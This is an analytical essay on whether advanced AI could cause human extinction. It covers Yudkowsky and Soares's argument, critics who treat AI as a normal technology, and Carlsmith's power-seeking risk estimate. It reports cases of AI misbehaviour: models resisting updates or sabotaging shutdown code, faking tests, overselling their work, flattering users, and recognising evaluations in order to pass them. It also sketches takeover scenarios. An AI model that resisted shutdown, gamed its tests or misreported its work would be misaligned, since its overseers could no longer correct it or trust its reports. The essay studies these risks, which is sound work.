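# Extinction risk from advanced AI and the case for stricter precautions

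## What the extinction claim says and why it concerns future systems

Extinction risk from advanced AI is the chance that AI more capable than today's will cause the death of every human. Some AI researchers, heads of AI companies and government officials take this risk seriously enough to want far stricter precautions for such systems than for current ones. Others consider it speculation. Advanced AI here means future systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work and can act for long periods without supervision. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

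People who make the claim differ widely on how likely extinction is. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, who put the chance at 10% over 20 years and on another occasion put the existential threat above 50%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, says many experts think the chance is around 10%. These figures are personal judgments, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them.

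The main worry is future systems, not the models of 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, concluded in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of escaping human control. It also found that experts disagree about whether later systems will pose such a risk.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and loss of control

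Extinction is the easiest of these terms to define. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take it to mean that all living members of *Homo sapiens* have disappeared. Existential catastrophe is broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, in *Existential Risks*, for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He did not count a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, however horrible, as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could eventually recover. Definitions still vary, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value.

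Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This can happen without anyone dying. People might cede control passively, by handing over one decision after another, or AI systems might actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both possibilities.

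Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of its power grid, banks and ports, and the system copies itself to servers abroad and blocks every attempt to switch it off. This is loss of control, even though everyone is alive and the power is still on. If engineers regain control after a terrible year, the country has had a disaster from which it can recover. If nobody ever regains control, and humanity lives on in comfort with no say over its own future, that is an existential catastrophe even though billions of people survive. Extinction means that everyone dies, including people on remote islands. It could also happen without any loss of control, for instance if a small group used an AI system that followed its instructions to design a pathogen.

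The difference between the terms affects what an argument has to prove, because evidence that AI could cause a terrible accident is not enough to show that it could cause extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, and reserved the far end of the scale for extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that extinction needs its own argument because people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, so one has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

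### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted in the essay *Technological Singularity*, Good wrote that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition people tend to forget. Yet the paper's abstract opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early.

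Researchers now call Good's loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of the research. For example, a model might find a way to halve the cost of training. Its developer would then spend the savings on a larger successor, which would find the next improvement sooner. The loop produces an explosion only if the gains keep speeding up. If good ideas get harder to find or chips run short, progress could stay steady or level off.

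Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined Good's intelligence explosion with the question of what such a machine would try to do. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues give a small example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and its performance in training had not revealed the difference.

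The other half of Bostrom's worry concerns instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final aim. A system told to maximise a factory's profits or cure a disease would do better with more money and more computers, and worse if somebody switched it off. Whether real systems will act on this logic is an open question, and Sienicki and Sienicki caution that it does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. But a system could act on this logic without hating people or even being conscious. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed a full argument that AI with misaligned goals would cause human extinction.

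The idea reached a wide public in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people eventually signed. They called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The leading labs did not pause. The letter mentioned propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", but not extinction by name. It also contained the basic idea of a graduated regime, that confidence in a system's safety should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects".

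The signatories also endorsed an earlier suggestion from OpenAI that developers might agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at full speed for 100 days, deliver about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This measure appeals to rule-makers because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. It is an imperfect guide to ability because, as Bengio and colleagues note, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

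Two months after the letter, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence, 22-word statement that called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but leaders from Meta had not signed. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short text might open up discussion. The statement gives no mechanism, probability or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. The press release did specify that the danger lay in "advanced, future AI systems".

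### How advanced AI would differ from today's models

One difference is how long a system can work without anyone checking on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a measure called the 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time people need for software tasks that a model solves with 50% probability. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

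METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast progress in the abilities relevant to AI research and development. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach tasks that take a full working year in under two years. Fithian's reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems is a reason for caution about such projections. It found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Success on half of week-long software tasks is also still far from the ability to operate for months in the open world while people try to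 stop the system.

Advanced AI would also differ from today's models in being more capable than its supervisors. AI already surpasses people in some narrow fields. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites AlphaGo Zero, which went in three days from no knowledge of the board game Go to playing better than any human. Because Go has a score, people could see that the program won even when they could not follow its moves. Much important work has no score, and today's models are weaker at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Advanced AI, by definition, would have closed most of this gap with people.

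AI already helps build its successors, which blurs the line between present and future systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

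In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The extrapolation depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds, because an intelligence explosion requires research speed to keep rising, not just to double and stay there.

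### The case for a separate regime

Company rules and some laws already tighten as models become more capable. The case for going further starts from the fact that engineers usually make things safer by learning from failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules for the next aircraft. This works because there are still people who can act on what the investigators learn. That would be impossible after a failure that killed everyone or left nobody able to correct the system. So for a system capable of such a failure, the evidence of safety would have to come before the first serious failure.

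If weaker systems fail first, and in smaller ways, developers will surely learn something from those failures, but the lessons may not carry over to stronger systems. A fix that works on a model too weak to get around it may fail on a more capable one. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to determine whether and how the behaviour of today's models would scale into loss of control.

Oversight raises a similar problem because current safety testing assumes that people can tell good answers from bad ones. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading their human judges but no more accurate. Once the work is too difficult for people to check, their approval may measure little except persuasiveness. Rules for advanced AI would therefore have to rely more on what people can still check, such as how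 much compute a developer used or which networks a system can reach.

The remaining consideration is time, because inspectorates and treaties take years to build. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people cannot leave every resulting problem for later AI systems to solve, partly because some problems would arrive before those systems do. If a law took three years to pass and METR's trend held that long, the time horizon would double ten times in the meantime, a roughly thousandfold increase. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made the point about timing in 2023 by comparing AI risk to pandemics, which the public largely ignored before COVID-19.

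### The objection that such rules rest on guesses

Nobody has seen the systems in question, so nobody knows how they will work or fail. Forecasts about them can be partly right, as Good's were in 1965. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, and the leading models of 2026 do run on artificial neural networks. But he also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, and it did not. Regulators who rely on such forecasts may act at the wrong time, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures.

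*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the position of Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, who holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof and that the extinction claim makes no testable predictions. Andreessen also sees a contradiction in an AI system that is clever enough to destroy the world but blindly follows a faulty rule. This last objection seems weak, because the agent in the coin game was competent at reaching the wrong place, and more skill would only have got it there faster. The objection about testability is harder to answer. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the thesis a "speculative hypothesis" and argues that it distracts from the concentration of computing power in a few firms. That political effect, if it exists, would not settle whether the risk is real. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting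 Intelligence* (2026) surveys other critics, who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, citing limits on compute and weak assumptions about growth.

The most careful review of the evidence so far is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), in which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged that the overall evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. No study showed convincingly that its results would hold outside the laboratory. The studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the findings already lag behind current systems.

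Uuk and colleagues also argue that part of this gap may never close. Nobody can responsibly release a dangerous system to find out whether it escapes, so strong evidence about the worst capabilities may be unobtainable in advance. A government that waits for proof might not get it until the event happens. The same reasoning is awkward for advocates of strict rules, because it leaves them with no obvious test for when the rules could be relaxed. Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in the capacity to evaluate AI systems. That is a fairly cheap precaution, and it would be useful even if the guesses about advanced AI turn out wrong. Halting development would cost far more, and the case for it depends on how good the arguments are that advanced AI would actually kill people.

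## Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Soares is now its president. Collier writes in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, that Yudkowsky originally aimed to build a superintelligence, not to prevent one. MIRI makes much the same case as the book in its statement *The Problem*, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

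In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Adler points out in a review that the book does not predict when superintelligence will arrive, what technology will produce it or how exactly it would kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares consider those "hard calls", because small changes in the world could change the answer. An "easy call" is a prediction about where things end up, whatever the path. They think extinction is an easy call, like predicting that an ice cube will melt in a glass of water even though nobody can predict how each molecule will move.

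Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers train AI models rather than writing them, so they do not choose a model's goals directly.
2. Many different goals fit the same behaviour in training, and the one a model learns is likely to come apart from human welfare in new conditions.
3. Resources and freedom from shutdown are useful for nearly any goal.
4. A far more capable system would win a conflict with humanity.
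5. Nobody could correct the first failure of this kind.

The first two are empirical claims about machine learning, which experiments on real models can support or undermine. The third is mostly conceptual, because it follows from what it means to pursue a goal. The last two are partly conceptual, but they also depend on how much intelligence can achieve and how suddenly it will grow, which nobody knows yet.

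### Step 1: Developers do not choose a model's goals directly

A modern AI model is a file of billions or trillions of numbers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to these numbers to improve the model's output. People write the algorithm, but they don't write the finished numbers the way they write an ordinary program's instructions, and nobody knows what most of the numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI as grown rather than crafted. Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, compares designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution.

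MIRI's 2026 memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* gives the example of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The company wanted a truth-seeking AI and told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. Musk tried changing the standing instructions Grok receives before each conversation, and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model.

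Few people dispute that developers have only indirect control over AI, but Collier questions how much follows from this. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected people to write advanced AI by hand, yet he still concluded that its values would become alien as it rapidly improved itself. If superintelligence is dangerous for that reason, the way companies make today's models hardly matters. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that both technologies lead to the same danger by different routes. But if the conclusion stayed the same when the technology changed completely, it probably doesn't depend much on evidence about either technology.

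El Louadi adds, correctly, that a model's opacity is not evidence that it has goals or plans of its own. Step 1 therefore shows only that we don't understand the model, and the case that it is dangerous has to rest on the later steps.

### Step 2: The learned goal comes apart from human welfare

The book's online supplement considers a robot trained to paint a barn red. The robot might end up pursuing any of several things, such as smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner or bright colours. Each of these goals gets the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a more capable robot that could arrange its own surroundings.

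The main analogy is with human evolution, which "trained" people to pass on their genes, but they ended up wanting things that used to go along with reproduction, like sex and sweet food. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, until technology made Oreos and Doritos possible. A small mismatch between what people wanted and what was good for them grew large once they had more power over their environment.

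Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an informal online poll asking whether people would pay $1 to have a "shady superbeing" put one of their chromosomes into each of a million children. Since people have 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children (1,000,000 / 46). By evolution's standard nobody should refuse, but about 49% of more than 1,500 respondents did. In the supplement, they warn against taking the poll too seriously, since some people may have distrusted the superbeing.

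Critics reply that evolution is the wrong comparison. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes that training a model is more like breeding animals. Natural selection has no purpose and cannot notice a mistake, whereas a breeder picks the animals with the desired traits and changes the criteria if something goes wrong. This is how people got dogs that are mostly friendly. Breeding seems to me a closer match to what AI companies do, but dog breeders never had to worry about a dog that understood breeding better than they did. MIRI uses the example of a tiger instead. Training a tiger not to eat you does not make it care whether you live, and a slightly smarter tiger would realise that it could stop you from whipping it by killing you.

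Another objection is that today's models behave rather well. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes them as "really nice and somewhat naive", even as companies train them harder and they grow more capable. Collier adds that models learn from human writing, which reflects human values and ways of thinking.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in another part of the supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. A model that cares about people and a model with odd drives that usually line up with helpfulness would both act helpfully most of the time, so telling them apart requires looking at unusual situations. In a test by Anthropic, nine of ten models acted out a willingness to let a person die rather than accept an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, faked tests when it could not solve coding problems. ChatGPT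 fed some users' delusions, although it would readily say when asked that doing so is harmful, so a model can know what kindness requires without acting on it.

These cases are good evidence that companies do not get exactly the behaviour they want, but weaker evidence for "alien" goals. The Anthropic test was contrived, and Collier notes that flattery has an ordinary explanation, since it keeps users coming back. A model whose goals are slightly off is very different from one whose goals leave no room for living people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect greater capability to turn the first into the second, as it did with junk food. No experiment has tested this directly, and I think it is the weakest step in their argument.

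### Step 3: Nearly any goal makes resources and survival useful

This step assumes that superintelligence will have goals at all. MIRI illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and switches plans when an opponent blocks one. MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular outcome, whether or not it has feelings. MIRI argues that long, difficult tasks require this kind of persistence because events keep disrupting plans, and that early chatbots were both aimless and bad at long projects because they lacked it. If so, METR's finding that models in late 2026 could finish week-long tasks is a reason to expect more goal-oriented systems.

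The rest of the argument relies on instrumental goals. If a system's goal is to move a ball up a hill, then anyone who stands in the way, switches the system off or gives it a different goal is an obstacle, just like a wall. MIRI describes three ways a superintelligence could kill people as a result. It might use up the air, water and land they need, remove them because they could build a rival, or make the Earth uninhabitable with the heat and waste from its factories. It could do any of these without hating people, just as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it.

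David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that even somebody who is better at everything can gain by trading with somebody who is worse at everything. Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence would therefore trade with us instead of killing us, but the law guarantees gains from trade only among parties that all stay alive. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. Horses could still do some work in 1950, but it was no longer worth the hay they ate. Suppose that people would produce goods worth *w* to the AI, that it could gain *c* by using their land, food and energy for something else, and that it would lose *k* by taking these by force. Leaving people alone is then better for the AI only if *w* > *c* − *k*, which comparative advantage does not guarantee.

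The horse analogy is awkward for MIRI, though, because horses did not go extinct, and MIRI itself says that their survival came to depend on how much people cared about them. A superintelligence that had picked up even a mild fondness for people from their writing might spare them. Musk has similarly suggested that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would keep humans because they are interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that nobody knows how to give an AI that exact desire, and that keeping humans is not the most efficient way to learn about the universe anyway.

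MIRI also argues that most goals an AI could have would be fatal to us, so not knowing which one it will have is no reason for optimism. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about a lottery draw should not put their chance of winning at 50%. But training draws only from goals that make a model useful to people, and nobody knows what share of those would be fatal.

### Step 4: A far more capable system would win

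MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each week they would do about 192 years' worth of thinking. A modern army would beat an eleventh-century one because of its technology, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to gain a similar lead over us. You can also be sure that Stockfish will beat you without knowing which moves it will play. The middle of the book tells a story about one possible takeover, which the supplement's *Resources for Part II* says is not a prediction. RAND researchers have studied the separate question of whether any method could physically reach every last person.

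MIRI admits that faster thinking would not speed up invention by the same factor, because experiments with cell cultures or in wind tunnels would still take as long. It answers that good planning can replace a lot of testing. Software developers at Google test several designs a day, but space probe engineers rely on careful plans and simulations because each real test is so expensive. A very fast mind could plan all its projects that carefully, and could favour tiny machines or microbes, which allow faster experiments. That sounds plausible up to a point, but MIRI doesn't estimate how much testing planning could replace.

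The writer Timothy B. Lee accepts much of this story. Adler reports that Lee fully expects an AI system to escape from a lab at some point, spread across the internet and do significant damage. But Lee doubts that the damage could amount to extinction, partly because being extremely intelligent may not make that much difference.

The argument also relies partly on its definition of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares define it as machine intelligence that is smarter than "humanity collectively", so such a system would outthink us almost by definition. The remaining questions are whether anyone can build one and whether outthinking people is enough to defeat them.

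### Step 5: Nobody could correct the first failure

Yudkowsky and Soares think the central difficulty is that engineers can test their ideas only while an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but the ideas have to work on the first try once the system is strong enough to do so. The book compares this to launching space probes, which engineers cannot repair once they are far from Earth. Adler gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost at a cost of more than $100 million, though NASA could try again after that failure.

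Testing is also hard because models can recognise a test and behave innocently to pass it, a finding MIRI's 2026 memo attributes to Schoen and colleagues (2025). MIRI compares testing to watching somebody hold power in a board game to find out whether they would abuse real power. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, by Scott Alexander, makes fun of the plan to fix problems as they arise. In it, a scholar beats a captive for having the wrong thoughts, then announces that the problem is gone because the captive has learned not to have them.

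Collier objects that this step depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book hardly defends. If AI improves gradually, the first dangerous system will resemble earlier ones that people can learn from. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the sudden rise of human beings doesn't show that AI will jump either, because humans pulled ahead for reasons specific to evolution. Each generation of animals learns a great deal, but nearly all of that learning is lost when the animals die.

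Yudkowsky has replied that the argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. I think this is partly right. However smooth the progress, there will be a first system that could take over, and it may behave differently from its predecessor because it has the chance to do so. But it matters a lot how long people have to prepare. A commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement asked whether three years of working with near-human AI would change its conclusion, and suggested that having that much time would make the chance of takeover much harder to judge. Developers could use the time to build systems that detect a misaligned AI and shut it down. Adler notes that such systems would also have to work the first time they were needed, but is torn because extra layers of protection seem like they should help.

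### AI as a normal technology

The main opposing view comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal even though both transformed the world. They describe current AI as normal technology, predict that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it that way. They reject both hopeful and fearful accounts of AI as something like a separate species.

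Part of their case concerns how quickly AI will spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process of adopting those products and adapting to them. A language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product, and the gap between them is big. A model that passes an exam may still be of little use in a law firm. If this is right, powerful AI will spread slowly enough for people to find and fix many failures along the way, which undercuts step 5.

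*AI as Normal Technology* also distinguishes capability from power. It argues that humans owe their power to tools, not to raw intelligence. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do but could do far less. AI is one more tool, so it strengthens defenders too. There are also many ways to control a system besides giving it the right goals. Companies can audit and monitor it, build in fail-safes, and apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving it only the access it needs. An agent that books flights needs a calendar and a card with a spending limit, but not the passwords to the company's servers. None of these controls requires anyone to know the agent's true goals, so most of the argument in steps 1 to 3 is weaker.

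MIRI responds that a superintelligence buried underground with no network connection would be safe but useless. People are building AI to change the world, so they will give it the access it needs. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* makes a related point about an interview in which Narayanan described chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. It would be strange to call that normal, and it is hard to see what least privilege would mean for a system that runs the company.

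The debate over whether AI is a normal technology continued in 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treated the question as fundamental. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggested that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it does not make the essay false. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning it into a book planned for 2027.

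Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption seems strong for hospitals and courts, and they could be right about nearly the whole economy. But the argument is much weaker for the few AI companies where an intelligence explosion would start, because those companies can use a new model on the day it is ready. The speed-up that METR's staff estimated in the autumn of 2026 was at one of these companies, Anthropic.

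They also disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about policy. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, and they warn that confining AI to a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

### A test against the evidence from 2023 to 2025

In a paper dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi tested the argument against the recent record. The paper divides it into three steps (an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment) and finds no evidence for any of them. No system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Gains in experiments had levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers had produced every major new design. Models flatter their users, which looks like too much deference rather than a pursuit of power.

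Some of the paper's criticisms are mistaken. It says Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster within a decade, but the timing is one of the hard predictions they decline to make. It also counts sixty years without an intelligence explosion as evidence against one. For nearly all of that time, no machine could do AI research, so those years provide little evidence about what such a machine would do.

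El Louadi's two main charts also have problems. One shows AI progress as a straight line with no sign of a take-off. The line plots error predicted from the growth of training compute with a known formula, not measured results. If compute grows exponentially, *C* = *C*₀*e*<sup>*gt*</sup>, and error falls as a power of compute, *L* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>, then log *L* = log *a* − *b* log *C*₀ − *bgt*, which is a straight line in time *t* regardless of measured performance. The other chart shows that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100%.

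The paper called current models "narrow", which is hard to reconcile with 2026 systems that finish a week's worth of skilled work. It also described progress as entirely dependent on resources that humans control, but by the autumn METR's staff were crediting AI with most of the speed-up at Anthropic. That is still not the intelligence explosion Good imagined. People were running the research, and the models were poor at designing evaluations, which fits El Louadi's view that the new ideas come from humans. The paper concedes that its data could not rule out a later acceleration.

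The evidence on misalignment is mixed. Nobody has observed a lethal case, but Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect one before superintelligence. El Louadi states, without citing a source, that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude every year. El Louadi seems to have been less sure a little earlier. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) discussed reports that OpenAI models had sabotaged code meant to shut them down, and thought this might be a first sign of the misalignment others had predicted. MIRI's memo quotes Greenblatt (2026), who found that current models regularly oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not.

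The paper also calls the AI boom a financial bubble. If the bubble bursts, superintelligence may arrive later, but it would be no safer.

### How certain can anyone be?

Many of the book's critics share Yudkowsky and Soares's worry but think they are too confident. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor agrees with MIRI that AI will not stop at human level and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, but expects alignment to be easier. A review in Lawfare concluded that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built.

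The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book in a short review, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the discussion below that response, MacAskill wrote that the risk of AI takeover is high but not overwhelming, and that the right response is to try everything that helps a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automated AI research would bring three to five years of progress in one year, rather than godlike superintelligence. Bensinger acknowledged misreading MacAskill's position and said that the two sides seemed to agree on most of what matters for policy. Another participant, Buck, replied that the book centred on the much stronger claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and failed to justify it.

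That claim requires high confidence in every step. If the five steps were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 59%. To reach 90% overall, each step would need about 98%. The steps are not independent, and some deserve far more confidence than others, but I don't see how anyone could be 98% sure of step 2 on the present evidence. Adler is not certain of the argument either, and thinks it would be outlandish to accept even a 1% or 2% chance that superintelligence kills everyone if we can do anything about it.

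## Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, split the argument into six steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied them. Having a number for each step makes the argument easier to dispute. The report covers only catastrophes in which AI systems with the wrong goals permanently take power from people. This could kill everyone, but the argument doesn't depend on that. It also relies less on a sudden jump in AI ability than Yudkowsky and Soares's case does.

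### The six premises

The premises concern AI systems with three properties. Such systems beat the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. A chess program plans its moves, but it has no idea that somebody could unplug it, so it wouldn't qualify. Carlsmith calls the systems that do "APS systems" (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

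1. Timelines: by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. High-impact failure: some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina (65%).
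5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of the six probabilities is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, though the report still gives the older figures for the premises.

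Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. He puts alignment difficulty at only 40% because developers just need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, while people watch it and limit what it can do. Testing should also catch many problems in advance, unless the system deceives its testers.

### Which premises matter most

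Other people have put their own numbers into the argument. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report, expects APS systems to take longer and thinks it may be fairly easy to select for systems that don't seek power. His numbers multiply to 0.4%. Soares's quick guesses, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, multiply to 69%. The last column below shows what Carlsmith's 5% becomes if you replace his number for one premise and keep his other five, using Garfinkel's number first and then Soares's.

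| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Soares | Result if only this premise changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 85% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 100% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% | 90% | 1.9% to 11.6% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 50% | 95% | 4.0% to 7.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 95% | 3.9% to 12.2% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 100% | 4.1% to 5.4% |
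| All six | 5.1% | 0.4% | 69% | |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment matter most. If Carlsmith accepted Soares's numbers for just those two, the result would rise from 5% to 27%.

Soares expects alignment to be too hard to solve in the time between the first sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one, though he doesn't claim that it is harder than anything people have ever solved. He compares hoping otherwise to hoping that your code has no bugs. Carlsmith replied that he expects years of work with systems advanced enough to provide useful evidence, and that he gives some weight to the possibility that AI systems mostly just do what people train them to do.

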